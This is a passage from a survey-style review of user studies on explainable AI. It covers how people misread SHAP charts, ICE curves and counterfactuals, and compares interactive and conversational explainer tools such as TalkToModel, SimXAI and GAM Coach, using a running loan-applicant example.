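For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues interviewed 26 people who regularly used explanation methods at work. Fourteen were doctors and researchers who used them to understand models that diagnose illnesses from diabetes to rare cancers. The other twelve were policy researchers who studied models for financial decisions such as loan approvals. All of them had used local methods such as LIME and SHAP. Eleven said they understood the technical details of LIME, but nobody understood the inner workings of any other method.

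The interviewees usually looked at the five to eight features that contributed most to a prediction, and 21 also checked whether certain features counted for or against the outcome. All 26 liked getting some understanding of a deep learning model, and 18 liked comparing the importance of features. Their complaints were mostly about what happened after they had seen the explanation.

| Complaint | Interviewees who shared it (of 26) |
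|---|---|
| No conversation with the explanation is possible | 25 |
| No way to follow up interactively | 24 |
| No way to tell how accurate the explanation is | 24 |
| No way to ask custom questions | 23 |
| Too little support for explaining subgroups of cases | 21 |

One interviewee found it "extremely frustrating to just look at one explanation" for each prediction. Twenty-four people brought up a dialogue before the interviewers did. When asked what it should be like, 24 wanted to use it without writing commands, 23 wanted it to keep track of earlier questions, and 17 wanted the system to choose the explanation method.

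These preferences come from people who already used explanation tools, and none of them spoke as a refused applicant. A wish for dialogue is also weak evidence that dialogue would help, since most participants in the internship experiments preferred explanations that could lead to slower plans. Conversation alone would not resolve the complaint about accuracy, because a chatbot could describe SHAP values clearly without any measure of how faithful they are.

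### How a refused applicant might follow up

*Tell me more* (Wijekoon, Corsar and colleagues, 2024) sorts follow-up requests by their relation to the first explanation. For example, a refused loan applicant who has just seen a feature attribution may want to complement it with a description in words of what the scores mean, validate it by running a second attribution algorithm, or replace it with another type of explanation, such as a comparison with similar past applications.

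Validating an explanation with a second method is hard because the two methods may disagree, as gradients and Shapley values do about the applicant's six accounts. The applicant would then not know which to believe.

The categories come from earlier literature and from workshops with two companies. Three researchers who had once applied for loans chose the questions for the loan system. Both therefore describe what designers expect applicants to ask. Some evidence from users comes from a study in which 54 people played loan applicants and questioned a chatbot. In the group that could not follow up on an explanation, one person wanted to know more about why the system had rejected them, and another said they could not be sure the information was accurate. Several found the output too technical and asked for more explanation in words.

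### Data scientists who trusted the charts

A user who misreads an explanation may see no need to ask anything. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, found this problem even among people who build models for a living. They gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. Each participant also had charts from either SHAP or a generalised additive model, a directly interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature.

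The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For instance, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data, as an analyst might do to fill in missing values. The model's predictions therefore spiked at 38. Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything odd. One of the others was unsure why 38 mattered so much, but concluded that "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". Participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems, but rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

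The charts were faithful to the model. A spike at a single age should have looked as suspicious as the pneumonia model's plot for asthma, but several participants used the charts to explain away what they saw.

A follow-up survey tested how closely 197 data scientists and machine-learning practitioners examine explanations. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the feature names on the charts so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than those who saw the correct charts, but they were about as willing to deploy it, and few in either group voiced suspicion. Only 5.6% could accurately describe the score axis on a chart explaining a single prediction, and 54.6% did not understand it at all. Many of them mistook the scores for the model's predictions or for the labels in the data.

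People who had worked with machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. People who used the additive model also read its charts more accurately than SHAP users read theirs. One of the 11 original participants, who had grown sceptical of SHAP, said that using the charts was a kind of communication and wondered, "can the tool follow up?"

### Feeling informed

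People tend to think they understand a complex thing, such as a bicycle or the tides, until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the same illusion in people who read Shapley values. Participants with little technical knowledge of AI played private lenders on a lending platform. They saw a table of 16 loan requests with predicted risks of default, and the colour of each feature's cell showed how far that feature had raised or lowered the prediction.

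Participants rated their own understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several points. Forty took part with a moderator present and 107 took part online. The online participants also gave a rating before seeing any explanations.

| Stage | Online | With a moderator |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions without explanations | 4.33 | – |
| After exploring the Shapley values | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After describing in writing how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
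| After a test | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing the test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The test had eight questions about what the model would predict for new loan requests. Online participants answered an average of 2.66 correctly and moderated participants 2.85, compared with 1.86 for random guessing. By the end, the online participants rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanations.

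The fall in self-ratings does not show how much of the illusion came from the Shapley values, because almost anyone would lower their self-rating after a poor test result, and nobody took the same test without having seen explanations. But six participants who thought aloud while exploring the table gave some idea of how the errors arose. They looked for general rules in individual cases and remembered fragments, such as that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, but missed that another feature also played a part. Some assumed that a feature's effect was always in the same direction, and judged the model illogical when they found a case where it wasn't.

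Counterfactuals can also make people feel better informed than they are. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, asked 127 people to predict whether a simulated app would judge someone to be over the alcohol limit for driving. During training, some participants read counterfactuals (John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 5), some read causal explanations (John was over the limit because he drank 5 units), and a control group read only the verdict. Participants who read counterfactuals predicted more accurately than the control group, but no more accurately than those who read causal explanations. People still found the counterfactuals more satisfying and trusted them more, so a company can't tell which kind of explanation its customers understand better by asking which they prefer.

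### Errors without a faulty explanation

Users may draw a wrong conclusion because the explanation misdescribes the model. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, ruled this out by explaining only small decision trees and logistic regressions, for which they could check that every explanation was exactly faithful. Their 200 participants saw four types of explanation for a model that predicted the risk of a chronic disease. For each type, they answered "true", "false" or "cannot infer" to one statement that the explanation settled and one that it left open.

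One explanation was a bar chart of how important each feature was to the model. Nobody could use it to check the statement that a higher body mass index and more insulin would raise the predicted risk, because the bars showed only the size of each feature's importance, not whether an increase in the feature would raise or lower the risk.

Participants understood the bar charts and the plots of the model's decision boundary better than the counterfactuals and the model's own structure, but they also drew more unsupported conclusions from the charts and plots. Those who drew an unsupported conclusion were more confident than those who correctly answered "cannot infer". Making an explanation easier to read can therefore increase this type of error.

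### Invented assumptions

In the 2026 study that introduced *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people to find out how such errors arise. The participants had applied for a credit card before and had no training in machine learning. Each 70- to 90-minute interview concerned a fictional applicant, Alex, who wanted a higher credit limit. A neural network had given Alex a score of 31, and approval required 50.

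The participants saw a SHAP chart, a counterfactual and a set of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, one explanation at a time. An ICE curve shows how the model's output for one person changes when one feature varies and that person's other features stay the same. To draw one, a program replaces the feature with a series of values and queries the model at each. For the loan applicant with an income of 36, a debt of 8 and six accounts, the curves would look like this:

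| Feature | ICE curve |
|---|---|
| Income | Rises by 1 point for each thousand, with an extra jump of 8 points at 40 |
| Debt | Falls by 2 points for each thousand |
| Accounts | 20 points with up to one account, 30 with two to four, 20 with five or more |

For each explanation, the interviewers asked which three features had affected Alex's score most, whether a certain feature had helped or hurt, whether the score would rise or fall if that feature increased, and what Alex could change to reach 50. No explanation contained all four answers. Participants usually understood the information an explanation contained. When an answer was missing, they rarely said so and instead made an assumption about how the explanation worked.

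| Explanation | Question outside its scope | Assumption | People (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | Would increasing the feature raise the score? | A feature's contribution shows what changing it would do | 4 |
| SHAP chart | What could Alex change to reach 50? | The sign shows which way to change each feature | 3 |
| Counterfactual | Which features mattered most? | Those in the smallest set of changes | 7 |
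| Counterfactual | Did the feature help or hurt? | If it has to rise, its current value hurt | 4 |
| ICE curves | Which features mattered most? | Those with the steepest or most striking curves | 9 |
| ICE curves | Did the feature help or hurt? | Its current position on the curve shows this | 6 |
| ICE curves | Do the same trends hold for other applicants? | Yes | 9 |

One participant looked at three features with negative SHAP values and reasoned that "their values were low and we need to increase them". If the loan applicant applied this reasoning to the Shapley value of −10 for accounts, they would open more accounts, but their score would still be 20 with eight accounts instead of six. If they instead took a negative value to mean there is too much of something, they would close accounts, but they wouldn't know how many to close. Closing two would raise the score to 30, while closing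 five would leave it at 20. The value of −10 is correct, but it compares six accounts with the reference person's three and contains no information about any other number.

The assumption about steep curves also fails in the loan model. At the applicant's current position, debt has a steeper slope than income (2 points per thousand compared with 1), yet its Shapley value of −6 is the smallest of the three. The slope for debt does not apply to applicants who earn 40 or more.

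All nine participants also assumed they could add the effects shown on several ICE curves. Xuan and colleagues include what to change among the questions the curves can answer, but adding works only if the features do not interact. The loan applicant's curves show a gain of 12 points from raising income to 40, 12 from cutting debt to 2, and 10 from closing two accounts. Added to the current score, these gains give 54, enough for approval. The actual score after all three changes would be 40 − 2 + 10 = 48, because the income and debt curves both include part of the gain from ending the doubled deduction.

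### Why hidden details matter

Xuan and colleagues call such explanations leaky, by analogy with leaky abstractions in software. A programmer can use a simplified tool without knowing its inner workings until a task depends on the details it hides. Similarly, anyone can see on a SHAP chart that their income counted against them by 20 points. But to judge whether the chart also predicts the effect of a raise, they would have to know that SHAP compares them with reference cases and averages over many orders of adding the features.

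On this account, an explanation's limited scope is harmless as long as people ask only questions within it. Errors arise when people ask a question outside that scope and nothing in the explanation shows that they have done so. They then assume whatever answer seems plausible, and general habits of thought may affect which one they choose.

People may do this less readily on their own than they did in the interviews. The researchers asked every participant all four questions and told them to use only the explanation in front of them, and people tend to assume that a direct question has an answer.

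### More explanations did not correct the errors

The interviewers next showed all three explanations together on a dashboard, which contained the information for all four questions. Participants could have corrected themselves by looking at the right chart, but they tended to pick one explanation they found intuitive and keep using it. One person had ranked the features from the ICE curves, saw that the SHAP chart seemed to agree, and took this as proof that the curves show importance. Another could not understand the SHAP chart and kept using the curves for everything.

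Participants then questioned a chatbot built on a large language model. Like most conversational explainers, it picked a suitable explanation method for each question, ran it on the credit model and presented the result. Participants got the right information more easily, but often kept their earlier misreading. One still believed that a counterfactual lists the most important features, even after reading the SHAP values. Another noticed that the ranking of features for the whole model differed from the ranking for Alex, and found this "very confusing". The chatbot had answered their questions without telling them that the first explanation could not answer those questions.

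### Stating what an explanation cannot show

Research on teaching suggests a remedy. Texts that name a misconception, explain why it is wrong and supply the correct account change more minds than texts that give only the correct account. Xuan and colleagues built a chatbot on this principle, the Explanation Navigator, which handles each question in four steps:

1. Identify what the user wants to know.
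2. Check whether the explanation on the screen contains the answer, using a stored description of each method's purpose, workings and limits.
3. If it does not, tell the user so and give the reason.
4. Run a complementary method that does answer the question, and show the result beside the first explanation.

Suppose the loan applicant looks at a SHAP chart and asks whether to open more accounts. The chatbot would reply that the chart explains the current score and does not show what would happen if the number of accounts changed. It would then show the ICE curve for the number of accounts, in which the score rises to 30 only with two to four accounts.

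The researchers tested the system online with 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. Each person saw either SHAP charts or ICE curves for two sample applicants. One group received only the explanation and a short note about what it shows. A second group also had a chatbot that stopped after step 3, and a third had the full system. Then, without a chatbot, everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants. The right answer to six of them was "cannot tell from this explanation".

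| Correct answers | Explanation only | Scope stated | Scope stated and complementary explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| SHAP, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |

The first figure is very low. The unanswerable SHAP questions had three or four options each, so someone who picked at random would have recognised about 28% of them as unanswerable. A participant who correctly guessed how the model behaves could still get no credit, because the test measured whether people knew what the chart supported.

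Telling people what their explanation could not show helped, but without further help they still misjudged half of the unanswerable questions about SHAP and about two thirds of those about ICE curves. They also rated the SHAP chart as less detailed than people who saw only the chart did. Adding a complementary explanation removed this dissatisfaction and produced a further large gain in accuracy. Xuan and colleagues suggest that seeing the two explanations side by side makes the limits of the first clearer.

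### What the trial leaves open

The trial shows that a complementary explanation adds something to a statement of scope. It doesn't show the reverse, because no group used an ordinary chatbot, which would have given complementary explanations without stating the scope. The evidence that stating the scope adds something comes from the nine interviews.

The groups with a chatbot had other advantages as well. They spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the group without one. Their instructions also told them to find out what the explanation could and could not provide, which may have made them readier to choose "cannot tell". This is unlikely to be the whole reason for the gains, because their accuracy on the answerable SHAP questions rose too. (The overall accuracy reported for SHAP, 49.3% without a chatbot and 76.0% with the full system, is 4 to 5 points higher than the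 separate figures imply.)

The same instructions also affect the finding that 77.5% of the questions people typed fell outside the scope of the explanation on the screen. Participants had to ask at least five questions about each sample applicant, and the interface offered suggestions designed to probe the explanation's limits. A language model also sorted the questions, and its out-of-scope category included requests to explain terms and broad questions about the AI system. People using a real lender's website might ask fewer out-of-scope questions, or different ones. Still, the most common out-of-scope topics match the errors in the interviews. People with a SHAP chart most often asked what to change, and people with ICE curves most often asked which features mattered most.

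The test came straight after the practice session, so it does not show whether people would remember the lesson a week later. It covered one credit scenario and two types of explanation, and left out counterfactuals, which seven of the nine interviewees had misread as rankings of importance. It also measured whether people recognised the limits of a chart, but not whether they made better decisions about a loan.

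The full system depends on a language model to choose the right method for each question. In a random sample of 100 questions, it chose an appropriate method for 83. For the other 17, a user could receive an explanation that did not fit the question, along with a confident but mistaken account of why it fit.

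## Tools that let users ask follow-up questions

Some tools let users ask follow-up questions without putting them into words. The refused applicant can lower the debt on a screen to see how the score changes, or mark a step in the suggested plan as impossible to get a different plan. These tools allow only certain changes, while a conversational explainer accepts questions in ordinary language and has to interpret them.

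### Changing the inputs

The What-If Tool is a visual interface in which a user edits a case and sees how the prediction changes. *GAM COACH* (Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2023) lists it among the tools that help developers debug their models. *An Interactive Interface for Feature Space Navigation* (Cappuccio, Beretta and colleagues, 2024) presents Feature Space Navigator, an interface that a loan applicant could use.

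One tool shows a slider for each feature, with colours for the model's score at each position. It calculates the colours for each slider by varying that feature across its range, keeping the others at their current values, and querying the model at every step. It recalculates the colours each time the user moves a slider.

Each slider is in effect an ICE curve, but querying the model again after each change keeps users from adding up gains that overlap. If the loan applicant raises income to 40, the score becomes 32 and the colours on the debt slider change, because each thousand of debt now takes away one point instead of two. Cutting the debt to 2 then raises the score to 38, and also closing two accounts raises it to 48. The applicant therefore sees a refusal at 48 points instead of the 54 points that the separate curves suggested.

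With 20 features and 50 positions on each slider, the program needs 1,000 queries per move. Covering every pair of features would take 475,000 queries. The sliders therefore show the effect of one further change at a time, and a user who needs two changes has to find them by trial and error. In an example from Cappuccio and colleagues, an applicant asks for a smaller loan and the model still predicts a bad credit risk. The applicant then changes the length of the loan, and the model predicts a good credit risk.

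The interface leaves users to search for an approved profile themselves because they know best which changes are hard for them. But they may stop at the first one they find, even if another would be easier to reach. Cappuccio and colleagues had not yet run a user study.

### Changing the constraints

GAM Coach searches for recourse plans itself and lets the user set limits on the search. It offers five plans at a time. The user can then say how hard each feature is to change, set an acceptable range for it, or cap the number of features in a plan, and ask for five more. It works on generalised additive models, including those with joint effects for pairs of features. It uses integer programming, as Ustun and colleagues did for linear models, and took 0.5 to 3 seconds per plan on a dataset with 120 features.

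The difficulty ratings multiply a feature's cost by 0.1 for "very easy", 0.5 for "easy", 2 for "hard" and 10 for "very hard". Rating a feature "impossible" removes it from the search. Suppose each thousand of debt the loan applicant pays off initially adds 2 to a plan's cost. If the applicant rates debt as "easy", the plan that clears the debt has a cost of 16, and the plan to earn 48 and close two accounts still has the same cost. The debt plan has the lower cost only if the applicant rates debt as "very easy", which reduces it to 9.6. Users may therefore need several attempts to get the effect they want. In the study of GAM Coach, 28% of the participants who set a difficulty changed it again immediately, mostly from "easy" to "very easy" or from "hard" to "very hard".

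For that study, Wang and colleagues asked online workers to pretend they had been refused a loan and find a plan they liked. Of the 41 who passed a quiz about the tool, 33 chose a plan made after they had set preferences, and eight chose one of the first five plans. Their preferences differed widely. Nine of the chosen plans came from people who considered the loan amount impossible to change, and six from people who considered it very easy to change. The median participant went through three rounds, or about 15 plans. The study had no control group, so participants may have favored later plans partly because there were more of them.

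The tool also has sliders for testing other values, and 32 participants used them although the task did not require it. They tried 99 features in total, 60 of which were not in the plan on the screen. Seven participants reported plans that made no sense to them. One could not see why asking for an extra $13 would get a loan approved and thought it "seemed like a bug".

GAM Coach can also issue a receipt, digitally signed by the lender, that records the date, the applicant's data, the plan and a fingerprint of the model. An applicant could use the receipt as proof if the lender had promised to honour the plan.

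*ReasonX* accepts constraints as equations and inequalities, and it returns every profile that satisfies them instead of a single plan. It works on decision trees, and the loan formula can be written as a small one. If the applicant asks for an approved profile with an income of 36, the program reports that none exists. The applicant can then replace that constraint with an income of at most 45. The program now returns all profiles with an income of 40 to 45, a debt no larger than income minus 40, and two to four accounts. Because this answer has the same form as a constraint, the applicant can add to it in the next question.

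A user can also ask about a group of people by leaving some features unspecified, or require that a profile get the desired prediction from two models. In one demonstration, *ReasonX* compared decision trees trained on two halves of an income dataset. A capital gain just above $5,095.50 changed the first tree's prediction, but the second tree required more than $5,119. Advice to reach $5,100 would therefore have failed if the second tree had replaced the first.

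For neural networks and other complex models, the program reasons about a surrogate, which is a decision tree trained to imitate the original model. One small surrogate agreed with the original model on 92.1% of new cases. If the program finds no answer, it may be because no suitable profile exists or because the surrogate is inadequate. On a German credit dataset, surrogates trained on the neighbourhood of each case produced a contrasting profile for only 65% of cases, because some neighbourhoods were too narrow to reach the decision boundary. When the program finds a region, it can check the result by sampling 10,000 profiles from it and querying the original model. Users write their constraints in code, so the tool suits developers better than applicants, and its makers have left user studies for future work.

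### One question in TalkToModel

Sliders and constraints leave users to work out which operation would answer their question. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, criticise the What-If Tool and similar dashboards for this. Their own system, TalkToModel, lets people type questions about any model that classifies rows of a table. Suppose a doctor who uses a diabetes model asks for the three most important features for people older than 35. TalkToModel handles the question in five steps:

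1. Parse the question. A language model translates it into a short formal command, "filter age greater than 35 and topk 3". The program blocks any token that the command language does not allow, so the result is always a valid command, though it may be the wrong one.
2. Run the command. The program selects the patients over 35 and computes feature attributions for them.
3. Select an explanation. It runs LIME with four kernel widths as well as Kernel SHAP, and keeps the attribution that scores best on a test of faithfulness.
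4. Reply. It inserts the results into a prewritten template that also names the group of patients.
5. Carry the context forward. If the doctor next asks what would happen if they were twenty years older, a command that looks up the last filter tells the program that "they" are the patients over 35.

The test in step 3 adds small random noise to the features that an attribution ranks highest and measures how far the prediction moves:

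Faithfulness = Σ average |f(x) − f(x with noise in the top k features)|

The sum runs from k = 1 to half the number of features, rounded down. The idea is that disturbing truly important features should change the prediction most.

With three features, as in the loan model, the test considers only the top-ranked feature. If the noise added to income and debt is the same size in thousands, the noise in debt moves the applicant's score twice as far. An attribution that ranks debt first therefore gets twice the test score of the Shapley values, which rank income first. One that ranks the number of accounts first gets zero, because a tiny change in that number crosses no boundary. The test therefore rewards accuracy about very small changes, which may not be what the user asked about. Slack and colleagues report that selecting explanations this way beat each single method on almost every measure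 and dataset, but those measures closely resemble the selection test because they also disturb features and record how the prediction moves.

### How well TalkToModel worked

The program trains its parser by filling 687 question templates with the feature names and values of a new dataset, which typically gives 20,000 to 40,000 examples. Slack and colleagues tested the parser on questions that crowd workers had reworded. They counted an answer as correct only if the whole command matched.

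| Dataset | Test questions | Familiar command structures | New command structures | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | about 200 | 74.6% | 44.6% | 63.5% |
| Criminal defendants | 146 | 76.9% | 24.1% | 66.4% |
| Diabetes | 190 | 84.4% | 51.2% | 76.8% |

These results are for the best parser, a T5 language model trained on the examples. GPT-J, with only a few examples in its prompt, parsed at most 45% of the questions correctly on any dataset. A wrong command can be hard to notice, because the program still runs it and returns a well-formed reply to a different question.

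The system's command language can express 30 of the 31 standard questions in the question bank by Liao and colleagues.

In the user study, 45 health workers and 13 people with graduate-level training in machine learning answered ten multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model. They used TalkToModel for five and a popular point-and-click dashboard for the other five. They could also choose "could not determine".

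| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Health workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Health workers: answers that were correct | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Machine-learning group: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Machine-learning group: answers that were correct | 62.5% | 100% |

Health workers got about 79% of the questions right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard, counting "could not determine" as a failure. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard. Most health workers (73.3%) said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel in future, but 53.8% of the machine-learning group agreed, even though they had made no mistakes with it. One person in that group preferred to look at the data and reach a conclusion without help.

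Users could answer every question with either tool, such as what a patient's predicted risk would be after a change in weight. Almost half of the mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions about the top features for a single patient. To answer these, users had to open the right tab, select the patient and sort the features. The study therefore shows that people find a particular result faster and more reliably by asking for it. It did not test what they would conclude from the result, or whether they would notice when the system could not answer a question.

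### Letting a language model call the methods

TalkToModel's rules for context can fail on simple follow-ups. In one conversation, a user asked what the model would predict if a patient's glucose were 50, and then what it would predict "if it was 105". TalkToModel left the glucose at 50 and set the body mass index to 105.

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SIMXAI*, replaced the parser, context rules and reply templates with one language model that can call functions. SimXAI gives the language model the conversation so far and descriptions of 11 functions, most of which correspond to categories in the question bank. One function returns a prediction, another explains it, and others find changes that would alter or preserve it. If a function is needed, the language model selects one, fills in its inputs from the conversation and prompts the user for any that are missing. It then calls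 the function and puts the result into words. Developers can add a function by writing a description of it, without retraining the language model.

| Test | Questions | Correct function chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Single questions | 462 | 86% |
| Short conversations | 26 | 88% |
| Long conversations about a sentiment model | 40 | 92.5% |
| Long conversations about a heart-rate model | 31 | 96% |

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that results are higher for conversations because context makes the user's intention clearer. However, the conversation tests are small, and GPT-5.1 wrote the long conversations, basing some of them on the list of functions, so the questions may fit the functions unusually well. The percentages are also not comparable with TalkToModel's parsing accuracy because they measure only whether the right function was chosen. A call to the right function with the wrong patient or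 glucose level would still pass.

Replies that the language model writes itself can misstate what the function returned, a risk that templates avoid. Human judges found that 93.6% of replies about the sentiment model and 91.5% of those about the heart-rate model reported the result accurately. If errors in choosing a function and in reporting its result are independent, the system would do both correctly for between 79% and 90% of questions.

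Thirty people without special expertise then used two versions of TalkToModel, the original and one with SimXAI in place of its conversational parts. Both versions used the same diabetes model and explanation methods.

| | Original TalkToModel | With SimXAI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, leaving out "unable to answer" | 59.0% | 92.1% |
| Correct, counting "unable to answer" as wrong | 53.3% | 84.1% |
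| Messages per correct answer | 2.70 | 1.32 |
| Time in the chat | 7.4 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Preferred by | 16.7% | 80.0% |

The 59.0% is far below the 91.8% that health workers achieved with TalkToModel in the earlier study, but the participants and questions were different. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately included follow-ups such as "How about this patient's…?", which depend on context, a known weakness of the original system. Many of the other questions asked for simple facts, such as the number of features in the dataset. The comparison is good evidence that a language model handles context better than fixed rules, but not that it helps people reason about a model.

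### Language models that discuss an explanation freely

Developers can also train a language model on example conversations about explanations and let it answer without calling a function. Such a model can respond to questions outside any fixed list. It can use general knowledge to tell the loan applicant what a Shapley value is. But if the applicant asks whether two accounts would be better than four, a model without access to the loan formula might answer that fewer is better, although both numbers earn the same 10-point bonus.

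*INTERROLANG*, by Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, uses both approaches. It adapts TalkToModel to models that classify text, for example by labelling tweets as offensive. A small trained classifier identifies what the user wants, and it was right for 79% to 84% of the questions that study participants typed. For most requests, the program then runs a method such as integrated gradients on the text model. But users can also ask for a rationale, a justification in plain words, which a different language model writes.

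In a small test, six people, four of whom had co-written the paper, tried to guess the text model's prediction from the explanations. They were right in 94.7% of the cases where they had seen a rationale, the highest figure for any type of explanation. The result also has a simpler explanation than insight into the model. In the basic version, the rationale writer receives the text model's prediction and an instruction to explain it, so a reader could work out the prediction from the rationale even if the reasons in it had nothing to do with how the text model works.

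### Two kinds of error

A conversational explainer can misreport a method's output or accurately report output that misdescribes the model. Suppose the loan applicant asks what their score would be without any debt. The true answer is 36.

| | Function returns | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 36 | 36 |
| Misreported result | 36 | 26 |
| Misleading method | 28 | 28 |

The function could return 28 if it relied on a surrogate fitted mostly to people who earn 40 or more. Such a surrogate would deduct only one point for each thousand of the applicant's debt. (An explainer can also report an accurate result that does not answer the question, the problem that the Explanation Navigator's statements of scope address.)

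SimXAI's scores of 91.5% and 93.6% measure only misreporting. A reply of 28 would count as faithful, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a reply can match a function's result even when that result is misleading. TalkToModel's templates almost eliminate misreporting, and its selection test is meant to reduce the use of misleading methods. A reader cannot check InterroLang's rationales for misreporting because there is no underlying result to compare them with.

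Users would struggle to notice either error because 26, 28 and 36 all look plausible. ECHO is a similar system whose makers expect users to have it try again until they are satisfied. Nguyen and colleagues criticise it because a satisfying answer may still be wrong. Showing the function's result next to the reply would let the applicant catch a misreported number, but someone has to query the loan model itself to catch a misleading method, for example by entering a debt of zero and reading the score.

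## Whether follow-up questions improve understanding and decisions

In the studies of TalkToModel and SimXAI, people could use the tool to look up each answer. A loan officer who questions an explainer about one application also has to judge the next application and notice when the model is wrong. Several trials have tested whether follow-up questions help with these tasks, with conflicting results.

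### Four outcomes

The trials measure four outcomes, which need not improve together:

- Satisfaction: whether people like an explanation and find it useful.
- Understanding of the model: whether people know how the model behaves. Researchers often test this by asking people to predict its output.
- Decision quality: how often people's own decisions are right.
- Appropriate reliance: whether people follow advice when it helps and reject it when it doesn't, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines the term.

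Suppose an AI system recommends the right decision on seven of ten loan applications. A loan officer who accepts every recommendation gets seven decisions right. An officer who catches one of the three mistakes but overrules one correct recommendation also gets seven right, even though the first officer caught no mistakes.

To measure reliance, researchers can ask people to decide alone first, then show them the AI's advice and let them change their answer. Two measures use the cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first:

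- Relative positive AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which a person who was wrong switches to the AI's correct answer.
- Relative positive self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which a person who was right keeps their answer although the AI is wrong.

Someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0. A low RSR is a sign of over-reliance.

### Understanding the model

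Conversation clearly improved understanding in a trial where a human expert answered the questions. The trial, reported in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2023), involved 120 university students and staff who had not done research on explainable AI. Participants saw five photographs that three image classifiers had labelled identically, with a LIME or Grad-CAM explanation for each classifier. They had to use the explanations to choose which classifier would be most accurate on new images. The classifiers' accuracies on a standard image collection were 84.1%, 71.6% and 56.5%.

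Half of the participants then discussed another example in a text chat. They believed they were talking to an AI system, but an expert was typing the replies. The other half read the static explanation for 15 minutes, the average length of a chat. Everyone then retook the test.

| Explanation | Group | Correct choices | Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | Trust in the explanation method (1 to 7) |
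|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Chat | 38% → 53% | 4.03 → 5.30 | 4.15 → 4.92 |
| LIME | Reading | 37% → 40% | 4.57 → 4.60 | 4.37 → 4.36 |
| Grad-CAM | Chat | 82% → 92% | 4.17 → 5.43 | 4.40 → 5.19 |
| Grad-CAM | Reading | 81% → 79% | 4.07 → 4.40 | 4.22 → 4.42 |

With both explanation methods, the chat group gained 12 percentage points more than the reading group, or about 0.6 of a question on a five-question test. LIME users had initially scored barely above the 33% expected from guessing.

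The 397 questions participants asked suggest why the chat helped. Only 16 were about how to read the picture, while 180 were about basic concepts in machine learning or explanation methods and 91 about how the methods work. Several people thought a Grad-CAM heatmap showed real heat coming from the animal, and one wondered how anyone could measure heat from a photograph. Zhang and colleagues write that they often failed to anticipate such questions, so a fixed explanation would probably have left some of them unanswered.

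Participants in the reading group could not ask questions, so the trial does not separate the effect of conversation from that of extra information. A page explaining that heatmap colours stand for importance might have produced part of the gain. The researchers also chose images for which the best classifier had the most sensible-looking heatmap. A participant who learned to pick the most sensible heatmap would do well on this test, but could be misled when a poor classifier produced a plausible one. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the added trust was misplaced.

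*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) made a closer comparison by giving both groups access to the same explanations. One group saw them all at once in a static report. The other clicked on questions from a fixed list, such as which features mattered most or what would happen if a feature changed, and received the answers one at a time.

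The trial had three phases:

1. Participants guessed whether each of ten people earned more than $50,000, without any help.
2. They studied explanations of a model's predictions for ten cases. After each one, they predicted the model's output for a slightly altered version of the case.
3. They returned to the ten people from the start and predicted what the model would say about them, again without help.

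The groups did about equally well on the first task, but the group that chose its questions did significantly better on the last one. The reported test statistic implies that a randomly chosen member of this group would outscore a randomly chosen member of the report group about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. However, the groups did not differ significantly in how well they thought they understood the model, in their confidence or in their predictions during the learning phase.

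Within that group, people who asked more about individual features tended to understand the model better (a correlation of 0.51). These questions may have helped, or more motivated people may have asked more and learned more. The best and worst performers both rated the "what if" answers as the least useful, although the best performers had used them much more.

One weakness of this result is that only 107 of the 200 people recruited remained in the analysis. Mindlin and colleagues excluded, among others, anyone who justified their final answers with "work-life balance", a random feature they had added as an attention check. These people may not have been paying attention, but they may also have misunderstood the model, and the trial was meant to measure understanding. If one type of explanation had led more people to make this mistake, the exclusions would have hidden some of its failures.

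### Preference without a measured gain

People can prefer an interactive explanation without reporting that they understand the model any better. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) showed 24 people explanations of an image classifier that identifies birds. Some explanations were static. Others had a slider that hid the less important parts, labels that appeared when the user pointed at the picture, or menus for editing the bird, for example by changing the colour of a wing.

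Participants significantly preferred the labels to both the static version and the editing menus. Their ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly among the four versions.

Twelve participants found the editing overwhelming. Six menus with two options each allowed 64 versions of a bird, and one edit could change several parts of the explanation. In 61 of the 72 editing trials, participants tried one change at a time and undid it before trying the next. Testing changes separately makes each effect easier to see but would miss effects that depend on a combination of changes. A static chart of the bird's features confused 16 participants, but six of them used edits to work out what it meant.

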